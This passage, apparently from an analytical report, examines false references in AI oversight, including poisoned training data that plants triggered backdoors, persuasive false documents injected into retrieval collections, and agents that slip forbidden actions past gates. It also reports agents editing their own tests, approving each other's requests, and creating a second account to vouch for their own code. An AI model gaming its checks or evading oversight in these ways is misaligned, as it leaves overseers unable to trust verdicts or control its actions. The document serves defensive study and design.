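For example, people label 200 outputs and find 20 failures. The judge flags 18 of the failures (a TPR of 90%) and 9 of the 180 acceptable outputs (an FPR of 5%). It also flags 13.5% of another 100,000 outputs that no person has read. The estimated failure rate among those 100,000 is (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 10%.

If someone relabels ten of the flagged failures as acceptable, the judge appears to flag eight of ten failures (80%) and 19 of 190 acceptable outputs (10%). The estimated failure rate for the 100,000 outputs then falls by half, to (13.5 − 10)/(80 − 10), or 5%.

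Shen and colleagues use a more elaborate method that keeps the TPR and FPR within plausible ranges, which makes the estimate more stable when there are few human labels. But the method derives these ranges from the same human labels, which it treats as correct, so false labels would shift the ranges too.

### Training data that seems harmless by itself

Clean data can strengthen the effect of false training data rather than weaken it. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues found that some poisoned data had little effect alone but created a *backdoor* when mixed with clean data. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

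Their simplest experiment used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The poisoned data included 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in one corner and the false label 7. It also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. After training, the network misread 9.8% of new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7 when they had the patch. When the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the error rate rose to 60.5%. The network almost never made this mistake on images without the patch.

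In the poisoned data, the digits 0 to 4 always came with the patch, so either the digits or the patch could predict the label 7. The clean images included the same digits without the patch and with other labels, which made the patch the better predictor. This is probably why the network also labelled other digits as 7 when they had the patch.

Two experiments with language models had similar results:

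| Behaviour | Poisoned data only | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Patched digits misread as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |
| Replies in German when the prompt names "Michael" | 0% | 72.0% |
| Misaligned replies under the trigger instruction | 6.7% | 15.7% |

In the German experiment, a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A person reviewing the lists would have seen only numbers. A copy of the original model trained only on these lists never replied in German. Another copy, trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary number lists, usually replied in German when a prompt mentioned Michael, but not when it mentioned other names.

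The third experiment trained a model on examples of an assistant gaming its grading criteria, together with an instruction that asked for this behaviour. Developers sometimes add such instructions during training to stop the behaviour from spreading to ordinary use. When the training data also included clean examples, the model gave more misaligned replies to unrelated questions, but only under that instruction or a similar one. Under an ordinary instruction, 4.5% of its replies were misaligned, close to the rate for the untrained model, so a test that used only ordinary instructions would have missed the change.

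Clarke and colleagues also describe the effect with a simple statistical model. The share of the unwanted trait that appears with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar their tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task or to the trigger. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give L = 0.03. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task gives 0.76, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

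The formula reproduces the general pattern, but the researchers chose its constants for illustration, so its closeness to the German result doesn't support it. The formula also doesn't explain why one model learned the behaviour from enough poisoned data alone. Apart from the digit network, the experiments used two small language models and data the researchers constructed, and nobody has yet tested the effect in the full training of a large model.

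Training data that has passed a safety screen can still make a model misaligned. In these experiments, a developer who tested the poisoned batch by training on it alone would have found little wrong, and the clean batch would have passed too. The digit network is the most similar to a checker, since it sorts inputs into categories. A monitor trained on similarly mislabelled examples might learn to approve anything with a particular mark, though Clarke and colleagues did not test monitors.

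### False entries in a database

Some checkers look facts up in a database instead of relying only on a fixed answer key or their training. *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* (2026) points out that if someone corrupts the evidence an automated fact-checker uses, the errors carry through to its verdicts. Most research on these systems assumes that the evidence is clean.

In *RAGStress*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) measured how false reference articles affect question-answering models. They turned multiple-choice questions into short reference articles, then made false versions that stated a plausible wrong answer in the same authoritative tone. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, answered 42.3% of the questions correctly without a database and 98.6% with the true articles. With the false articles it scored 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

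The drop below 42.3% means the false articles made the model get some questions wrong that it could answer correctly on its own. The test was severe because the model could retrieve only false articles in that condition. The 98.6% is also higher than an ordinary database would produce, because the researchers wrote the articles from the test questions and included the answers.

In *Architecture Matters*, Korn (2026) tested a less extreme case, with one false document per question in a collection of about 2.7 million Wikipedia passages. For each of the 921 questions, a search of the original collection had returned correct evidence among the top ten results. The four systems tested used the same language model, GPT-5-mini, but handled the evidence differently. Korn measured how often a false document written to be persuasive changed a correct answer to the attacker's answer.

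The simplest system gave the model ten passages and asked for an answer, and the attack succeeded 81.9% of the time. Another system let the model write programs to search and compare all the passages on a topic, which reduced the rate to 24.4%. With clean evidence, both systems answered about 92% of questions correctly, so the difference came from how they handled conflicting evidence.

Korn also tried a system in which ten copies of the model each read one passage and then debated the answer. The system often seemed to detect contradictions but couldn't reliably resolve them. Even with clean evidence, it gave no answer to 41.4% of the questions. Korn's version differed from the original design, however, and may have performed worse.

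## Where the comparison with passports holds and where it fails

A morphed photograph is an unusual kind of false reference because it matches the person it is supposed to match, but also matches someone else. Only some corrupted references in AI oversight have this fault, and whether a reference has it affects how a defender can find it.

### One reference that fits two things

Let x₁ be evidence that should pass a check and x₂ evidence that should fail. A reference r is *ambiguous*, and so fails to bind, when

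V(x₁, r) = accept and V(x₂, r) = accept.

For a morphed passport, x₁ is a live image of the accomplice and x₂ is a live image of the second traveller. The condition has to specify which samples should pass, because any usable reference accepts many different samples. A gate must recognise a passport holder who is tired, tanned or five years older. Ferrara and colleagues describe morphing as an attack on this tolerance.

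Specifications can be ambiguous in the same way. The specification in *Verus-SpecGym* that accepted pairs with a common factor required only that the two numbers not both be even, so it accepted (3, 6) as well as (3, 4).

*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a *weak* specification for programs written in Dafny, a language whose verifier proves that a program meets its specification. A specification is weak if two programs can both meet it and still return different outputs for the same valid input. One example program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too long, but its specification requires only that the answer not be negative. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the original program returns 462, but a program that always returns 0 also passes verification.

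The fault also occurs in serious software such as IronFleet, a verified system that runs across several computers. IronFleet carried out each request exactly once, but its specification didn't require this. Silva and colleagues recount that other researchers wrote a small patch that stopped it from removing duplicate requests, and the altered system still passed verification. A payment system with that fault could charge a customer twice.

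Of 3,910 specifications from two research benchmarks, 3,323 (85%) were weak. The benchmarks exist to test tools that write and assess specifications, so this figure is not an error rate for software in use. A weak specification may also be what its author wanted. For example, a route planner might be allowed to return any of several equally short routes. Software can show that x₁ and x₂ both pass, but a person has to decide whether x₂ should pass.

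A better checker can sometimes remove the ambiguity. *Robustness of Facial Recognition to GAN-based Face-morphing Attacks* (2020) points out that a morph shows a third face, which belongs to neither contributor, so a sufficiently good recognition system would reject both of them. This is hard to achieve for faces because of the midpoint geometry. A better checker wouldn't help with the ladder, because the verifier already applies the specification exactly and 0 is not negative.

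The passport comparison fits logs less well. As in Zhao's proof, a log that omits an unauthorized email is consistent with two histories, one with that email and one without it. But at a border the second traveller shows their face in person, while an auditor sees neither history and has to infer what happened from the log. The auditor may therefore have to answer "undecidable", which an automatic passport gate can do only by calling an officer.

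### Ambiguity and substitution

In plain *substitution*, someone replaces the true reference with a reference for something else, so evidence that should pass fails. Robertson and colleagues describe the passport version, in which an accomplice renews a passport with a photograph of a similar-looking client. The table compares the possible results.

| Reference | x₁, which should pass | x₂, which should fail | Passport example | AI example |
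|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Accept | Reject | The holder's own photograph | An answer key with the correct figure, 29 |
| Substituted | Reject | Accept | A lookalike's photograph | The leap-year key with 28 |
| Ambiguous | Accept | Accept | A morph | A sorting specification that checks only the order |
| Too strict | Reject | Reject | A photograph too old to match its holder | A test that requires an unstated function name |

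A morphed passport photo is a good model for weak specifications and overly broad permissions, but a poor one for tests that reject correct programs and for most false answer keys, which replace the right answer with a wrong one.

A fraudster may prefer a morph because a lookalike's photograph has to pass comparison with the accomplice. Robertson and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people who had received basic advice on spotting morphs still accepted 21% of 50/50 blends, a higher rate than for photographs of a similar-looking person.

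Ambiguity is also harder to notice afterwards. An operator who runs a few correct answers through a grader will discover a substituted or overly strict reference, because some of the answers will fail. They will all pass if the reference is ambiguous, so the operator also has to try an answer that should fail. A passport office can't run this test because it has no second traveller to try. Programs are easier to test. DafnyCert makes small changes to a program and looks for a version that still passes verification but gives a different output. It found one automatically for 3,055 of the 3,323 weak specifications (92%).

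### Who can change the reference

A traveller can influence the reference only by submitting a photograph, and can't edit the passport database afterwards. An AI agent may be able to edit its tests or log while it works, after it has seen what the checker looks for. Supervised enrolment keeps most morphed photographs out of passports, but carefully reviewing a test file doesn't help if the agent can rewrite it after the review.

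Unlike passport offices, developers can easily keep a copy of the reference where the agent can't reach it, as Atinafu and Cohen did with their evaluation program.

The agent's side often writes the log as well, and reviewers sometimes overlook this. Dai and colleagues had three AI models answer questions about agents' runs and quote the passages they relied on. The researchers then checked who had written each passage. Only 16% to 22% of the quotations came from material written outside the harness. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, the share of their evidence that came from anything other than the agent's own words.

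### How often the reference changes

A passport can carry the same photograph for ten years, but developers may revise a test suite every week, and each revision is another enrolment. If one enrolment in 1,000 lets in something false, the passport has a 0.1% chance of a false photograph, while a test suite revised weekly for ten years has about a 41% chance of at least one false entry (1 − 0.999⁵²⁰).

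Frequent revision also gives developers more opportunities to remove a false entry, whereas a morphed passport may stay in use until it expires. But it also means a reviewer must know which version was in force, because an email that complied with Monday's policy might break Tuesday's. Zhao's example therefore tests emails against "P-7, version 3" rather than just the firm's policy.

### Whether there is an original to compare with

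A border guard can check a passport photograph against the traveller, but a specification has to be checked against what somebody meant. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) treats that meaning as a set of intended behaviours, and notes that software can't compare a specification with this set because only the user knows it. In the Dafny examples in *claimcheck* (2026), every specification that the researchers had labelled defective still passed verification, because the verifier isn't given the original request.

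Sometimes even the user doesn't yet know exactly what they want. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes ordinary requests to an AI programmer as inherently incomplete. For example, someone who asks for a list of customers sorted by name may not have thought about how to order two customers with the same name, so there is nothing to check the specification against on that point until somebody asks them.

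In computer security, a *root of trust* is a part of a system that has to behave correctly because nobody could detect its misbehavior (the Estonian glossary AKIT takes this definition from ISO/IEC standards). A passport photograph doesn't quite fit the definition, since a live face, a fingerprint or an earlier photograph can contradict it. A specification comes much closer when its author is unavailable and nobody kept the original request. Logs and factual answer keys are more like passports, because there are independent facts about whether the agent sent the email and about the leap-year question, which a calendar can settle.

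### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A traveller's face and the gate's software have nothing to do with each other. An AI checker and the system it checks may have learned from similar data, and may accept the same falsehood. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge the same statements. If the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false statements, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then the share that both accept is

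p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false statements and their errors are independent, 1% of false statements will be accepted by both. That share rises to 4.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.36.

Choosing a checker from a different model family appears to help only slightly. In tests of 15 models, it reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 when the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal activity. In the example, that would lower the joint error from 4.2% to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would lower it to 2.0%, so improving accuracy can reduce joint error more than choosing a less similar checker. In the tests, pairs from the same family jointly accepted 9.8% of false statements, and mixed pairs accepted 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly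 worse.

These models judged fixed statements, and Gorbett and colleagues think errors may be more closely correlated when one model judges another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges inflated the accuracy of models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same provider or family, because a judge marks a wrong answer correct if it would have given the same one. The problem may also grow as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made mistakes that were more alike, though the models it tested are now old.

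Gorbett and colleagues can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They present a statement and its opposite separately, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. Suppose two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in 6 of those 10 they also both accept the true one. A checker can be certain of those six shared errors without knowing the arithmetic. In the other four pairs, at least one model rejected the true statement, so there is no shared contradiction to reveal the error.

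A reference that accepts both statements has the same fault as a passport that matches both travellers. The fault is easier to find in AI oversight, because the tester can present both statements and knows that exactly one should pass.

### Is this only data integrity under another name?

A security specialist could object that none of this is new, because false records and dishonest insiders are much older than AI and computer security has studied them for decades. In 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that business systems needed rules to keep data correct as well as secret. Their paper, which supports the objection well, is reprinted in Katzke and Ruthberg (1989), *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

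Clark and Wilson describe an employee who controls every step of a purchase. The employee orders goods from a fictitious company, records their arrival and authorizes the payment. The books balance even though no goods exist. To prevent this, they propose *separation of duty*, which assigns the steps to different people, and periodic checks of the records against the world, such as counting the stock in a storeroom. They also bar anyone who creates a program for changing the data from running it. An agent that edits its own tests and then takes them breaks the spirit of that rule. Their comments on the workshop also mention people who obtain more than one passport.

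Enrolment fraud gets past integrity controls such as hashes, signatures and hash chains. Dai and colleagues showed this with 28 false records. This matters in practice because companies often offer signed logs as audit trails.

But the reply works only if integrity is defined narrowly. Clark and Wilson's rules already covered records that were false from the start. Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* also defines integrity to include accuracy from the moment of collection, and counts honest mistakes as failures. By that definition, a morphed passport is an integrity failure, and the objection is right that the general problem is old. The label "insider fraud" fits less well, because it covers an employee who plants a false answer but not a weak specification written in good faith.

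Morphed passport photographs reveal a gap in one of the old remedies, checking records against reality. A stock count can expose a false inventory because a record of 100 boxes can't match both 100 boxes and 60. A morphed photograph can match two people, so an auditor who compares it with the accomplice will find no discrepancy. Checking an ambiguous reference against reality can therefore confirm it, unless the auditor also tests it with something it should reject. Software testers and biometric laboratories already run such tests routinely, but an audit that only reconciles records with the world would omit them.

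Clark and Wilson acknowledged that their approach works best where the data has an external equivalent. They gave weather forecasts as a difficult case because nobody can check a forecast until the day arrives. A specification may be even harder to check, because later events may never reveal what its author meant.

Separation of duty also assumes separate people. Clark and Wilson asked how a computer could tell whether two registered users were the same person. The same problem arose in a UK AI Security Institute test, when an agent created a second account to vouch for its code. Clark and Wilson also thought separation worked better when people had conflicting motives, because they would be less likely to conspire. But two AI models can approve the same false entry without conspiring. Giving them different names and separate permissions would formally satisfy the rule, but an operator would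 still have to measure how often both are wrong about the same entry.

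## Protecting references and repairing the damage when one is false

### Who may write and approve a reference

Separation of duty matters from the moment someone creates a reference. The party that will later be checked against the reference should neither write nor approve it. Passport offices follow this rule when they take the applicant's photograph themselves. For an AI agent, this means someone else writes the tests, and a program outside the agent's control decides which of its actions go ahead.

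In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) measured how much such a division helps. The design puts four roles between an agent and the computer it works on. A planner drafts each action, a gate checks it against fixed rules, an executor carries out only what the gate passes, and an auditor reviews the log afterwards. The agent can't write to the gate, its rules or the log. The test included 54 harmless tasks and 117 attempts to get a forbidden action past the rules.

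| Arrangement | Forbidden actions that got through | Harmless tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 98.3% | 0% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and a sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The largest drop came from adding a fixed gate of any kind. The last drop, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came from the sandbox, an operating-system feature that limits which files a program can change. The sandbox also caused all the refusals of harmless tasks, largely because the gate allowed work in folders that the sandbox blocked.

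Jing calculated the 7.7% with a simplified model of the sandbox. In a trial of the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks took effect (7.6%), but the model had predicted none of those five, so the close match is partly luck. All the tests ran on one computer, and none involved agents working together against the gate.

Instructing a model to be careful was a poor substitute. Three models from different developers were told to require explicit approval before anything dangerous, and Jing counted 78% of dangerous operations as permitted. That count is harsh because Jing included requests for confirmation, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own requests. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, never refused outright but asked for confirmation in about a third of all calls. A person answering those requests could have stopped some of the actions.

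An approval is also a reference, since the executor compares what it is about to run with what the gate approved. In an early version, the agent could change a file after the gate approved it. The repaired version stores a digest of the approved file, and the executor recomputes the digest just before running the file. In 31 cases of altered files and forged or reused approvals, this check raised the share of blocked attempts from 61% to 90%. Another early version accepted the same approval twice. Jing found both defects by running the attacks, after design reviews had missed them.

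Jing also quotes an industry analysis that agents, unlike people, can approve their own requests "by routing through each other".

### Changing a stored reference

Once someone has approved a reference, any change to it should create a new version. A version control system keeps every version, identifies each by its digest, and records who changed what and when. A grader can then use version 7 of an answer key and stop if the file's digest doesn't match the one recorded for that version. A correction becomes version 8, and version 7 stays available for anyone who needs to trace an old verdict.

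The history and digests need to be in a protected layer that the agent can't reach. Pirch and colleagues found that many agents lack such a layer. Jing kept the digests of the gate and its 17-rule policy file outside the area the agent could write to, so that any later change to the gate or the file would show.

A second person should approve each change to a reference before it takes effect, and needs to see exactly what changed and why. A reviewer can check "Question 12: 28 becomes 29, because 2024 was a leap year" against a calendar in a minute, but may approve a replacement file with 500 altered lines without reading it closely.

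Fixing a version also preserves its mistakes, so somebody has to review old references even when nobody has asked for a change. If a language model applies an answer key, recording the key's version isn't enough, because the model may change too. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends fixing the version of any model that generates code, logging every run, and treating each layer beneath the code as a component with its own version. Fixing the version of a commercial model may be impossible, since the provider can update it without notice. Even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same case. When Jing ran three models five times on each case at their least random setting, all five answers agreed in only 49% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

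### A compiler that reproduces its own corruption

The best way to protect a reference while it is in use is to compare it with another made independently. D-MAD does this with a second photograph, and an auditor does it with a mail gateway's log. An attack from the 1980s shows why the second reference has to be independent.

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, which the computer runs. Reviewers usually read the source and assume the executable does the same thing. The C compiler is written in C, so building a new one requires an existing one.

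*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes two alterations to a C compiler. When the altered compiler compiled the login program, it added a secret password that would open any account. When it compiled its own source, it added both alterations to the new compiler. Thompson could then remove the alterations from the compiler's source. Readers would find nothing wrong in the source of either program, but rebuilding the compiler with the existing executable would still produce a corrupt one.

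Rebuilding is a weak check on the executable here because the suspect executable does the rebuilding. A grading model would have a similar weakness if it reviewed an answer key it had written.

### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, worked out and proved a test for this attack, based on an idea that Henry Spencer had posted online in 1998. Let S be the compiler's source code, A the suspect executable, and T a compiler from somewhere else. In the simplest case, the makers of A say they built it from S, using a compiler that also came from S. The test then has three steps:

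1. Compile S with T, and call the result B.
2. Compile S with B, and call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

B and A will look quite different inside, because T translates code in its own way. But if A is honest, both do what S specifies, so both should translate S into the same output. Write c(s, k) for the result of compiling source s with compiler k. An honest A satisfies

A = c(S, A) = c(S, B) = C, where B = c(S, T).

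C came only from S and T, so if A contains Thompson's alterations, C will lack them and the comparison will fail. To prevent this, an attacker would also have to corrupt T so that it adds the same alterations.

T can be slow and can even contain malicious code, provided nothing in it affects these two compilations. Wheeler suggests that an organisation could keep a secret compiler just for this test. He applied the method to four compilers, including the large and widely used GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted one.

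A match shows that A corresponds to S, but S could still be harmful, so someone has to read it. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, because the method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler therefore advises first repeating the process that supposedly produced A, to see whether it gives A again.

The test also covers only the parts that differ between the two builds. Malka, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation*, put the corruption in a routine tool that tidies up finished programs. In a build of the Linux distribution NixOS, the corruption spread to 3,790 of the 3,791 command-line programs they tried, without making any functional test fail. Changing only the compiler wouldn't expose it, because the corrupt tool would alter both results in the same way. A second party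 who rebuilt the software from the same starting tools would get an identical corrupted copy.

### How often AI models make the same mistakes

Wheeler's test requires only that the two compilers don't share an elaborate, deliberate corruption, and they are very unlikely to share one by accident. Comparing two AI-written references requires more, because the references must not share ordinary mistakes either. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed that 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

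*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated that experiment with AI agents. The researchers obtained 48 working programs from various models, in three programming languages, and ran each on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

Much of the overlap came from one geometry mistake. The specification requires programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, although a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The mistake appeared across different models and languages.

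Taking a majority vote among three programs still helped. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the share that never failed rose from 56% to 68%. But the groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, and the worst had 419, which suggests that voting removed the isolated mistakes and had almost no effect on the shared one.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study of twelve models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, that proportion was below 30%.

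Models also tend to choose the same wrong answer to a factual question, which matters for answer keys. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

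People seem to differ from one another more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three AI models, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three models was GPT-4o, which is now old.

Suppose an AI model writes the answer key for 1,000 four-option questions and gets 50 wrong, and a second model answers the same questions and gets 25 of those 50 wrong. If the second model chose among the wrong options at random, it would give the same wrong answer as the key on about 8 questions, and comparing its answers with the key would expose the other 42 errors. If it picks the same wrong option as the key on 87% of the 25, it will match about 22 of the errors, and the comparison will expose only 28.

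A second model is therefore more useful for finding false references than for confirming true ones. When two answers to such a question disagree, at least one is wrong, however similar the models are, but matching answers may both contain the same mistake.

### How many items an audit has to check

Checking every item on file is often too expensive, so auditors check a random sample. If a fraction p of the items are false, one random item is true with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all true with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false item is therefore

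1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance, (1 − p)ⁿ must be 0.05 or less, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

| Share of items that are false | Sample for a 95% chance, if the auditor recognises every false item | Sample if the auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

The required sample is roughly 3/p and hardly depends on the size of the file, as long as the file is much larger than the sample. (In a file of 1,000 items with ten false ones, 258 are enough, because the auditor never draws the same item twice.)

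If 1% or more of the file's items were false, the auditor would have had at most a 5% chance of seeing none in a sample of 299. But a clean sample doesn't prove that the file has no false items. Sampling is also weak against an attacker who needs just one false entry, because a sample of 299 from a file of 1,000 has only a 30% chance of including it.

The basic formula also assumes that the auditor always recognises a false item. If the auditor recognises only a fraction d of them, the chance of finding at least one falls to 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ. In the experiment by Dai and colleagues, a majority of three people flagged 37% of altered agent records when they had nothing to compare them with. At that rate, if 1% of records are false, an auditor would need to check 809 records instead of 299 to have a 95% chance of flagging a false one. They also flagged 10% of unaltered records, so checking 809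 records would produce about 80 false alarms and about three correct detections.

If d is zero, no sample is large enough. This could happen when the morphs are high-quality and there is no second photograph, or when an AI auditor makes the same mistake that is in the key. An auditor can raise d by working out each answer before looking at the stored one, since Lee and colleagues found that AI judges often follow a false reference once they have seen it.

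### Withdrawing a false reference and repeating the checks

When an audit finds a false reference, the operator first has to stop checkpoints from using it. *Revocation* marks the reference as withdrawn, but it works only if checkpoints look up the reference's status. Web certificates have the same weakness, because some browsers don't reliably check whether a certificate has been revoked.

The operator then needs a list of every decision that relied on the false reference r. For each one, the operator recomputes the verdict from the original evidence x and the corrected reference r*, then compares this new verdict V(x, r*) with the old one, V(x, r). Only decisions whose verdicts differ need further action.

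How fully an operator can correct grades based on a false reference depends on what it stored. Suppose 400 agents were asked how many days February has in a leap year, and the grader marked them against the false answer, 28. If the operator stored the agents' replies, regrading them takes seconds. If it stored only passes and fails, it can change every pass to a fail, because only agents that answered 28 passed. But an agent that failed may have answered 29 or something else, and the operator would have to run the test again to find out.

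A corrected verdict doesn't undo what people or systems did because of the old one. A traveller with a morphed passport may already be in the country, and a developer may have used false marks to improve a model. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) describes experiments with coding agents that rewrite their own instructions and tools. In those experiments, damage from a corrupted benchmark persisted after a clean one replaced it, and only a repair designed with knowledge of the specific fault helped. If the operator has kept a version of the agent from before the corruption, restoring it may be safer.

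### Why provenance has to come first

Tracing depends on records made before anyone suspected a problem. Suppose a grader gives 200 verdicts a week for a year, and an auditor then finds a false answer in a reference used for every verdict. If the version history shows that the false answer was added at the start of week 40, the operator has to repeat 2,600 checks. Without the history, all 10,400 are suspect. DigiNotar had a similar problem because its records of the certificates it had signed were incomplete.

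People can rarely reconstruct such a history later, because they forget, software updates replace old tools, and whoever planted the false entry has a reason to lie. The problem also arises without an attack. Wheeler found that many organisations didn't record enough to regenerate their own executables, a step his test requires.

A useful record includes who made the reference, what material and tool versions they used, who approved it, and when it took effect. Each verdict should also include the digest of the reference it was based on. Keeping the evidence itself is harder to justify when it consists of travellers' faces, so an operator may be unable to repeat some checks.

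The recording software needs testing too. When eight processes wrote to Jing's log at the same time, 31% of the records disappeared without any error message. Making the processes take turns stopped the loss, but each entry then took about 4.5 times as long to write.

### Who checks the issuer?

Every protection described so far relies on some other person or thing being sound. To check a reference, an auditor needs a second reference, which also needs checking. This can't continue forever, so every system eventually trusts something without a further check, and its designers can choose where the checking stops.

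| Stopping point | What it adds | What people still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, such as a chip that holds a signing key | Ordinary software can't copy the key | The chip's maker, and whoever decides what the chip signs |
| Several institutions that must all agree | One dishonest institution can't approve a false reference alone | That the institutions use different evidence and don't collude |
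| A public log | An issuer can't act in secret | That somebody reads the log and recognises false entries |
| Human inspection | A person can compare the content with what its author meant | The inspector's skill and honesty |

Hardware is hard to alter remotely but also hard to examine. Thompson warned that his attack would work below the level of the compiler too, and that a well-made alteration in microcode, the instructions built into a processor, would be "almost impossible to detect".

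Requiring several institutions to agree protects best when their errors are independent. If each of three institutions wrongly accepts one false reference in 100, independently of the others, all three will accept only one in a million. But if all three look at the same morphed photograph, the second and third may add almost no protection. The requirement also excludes some honest applicants. If each institution wrongly refuses 2% of them, again independently, about 6% will fail to get all three approvals.

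Public logs, such as those of Certificate Transparency, suit references that anyone may see. If the answers to a test must stay secret, an operator can publish their digests instead and later prove that it hasn't changed the answers.

Human inspection works best on something small. Malka and colleagues describe a project in the Linux distribution GNU Guix that reduced the prebuilt executables it has to trust to a few hundred bytes and builds everything else from human-readable source code. A specialist can realistically examine that much, but not all the executables in an ordinary compiler toolchain. People are much less reliable when they have to judge thousands of photographs or log entries.

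The best stopping point also depends on the kind of reference. For a log, it makes sense to have several parties record the same events, because they can do so independently. Extra institutions help less with a specification, because only the person who asked for the work can confirm it. Showing that person examples of what the specification would accept, such as the empty list from the sorting function, can reveal a missing requirement.
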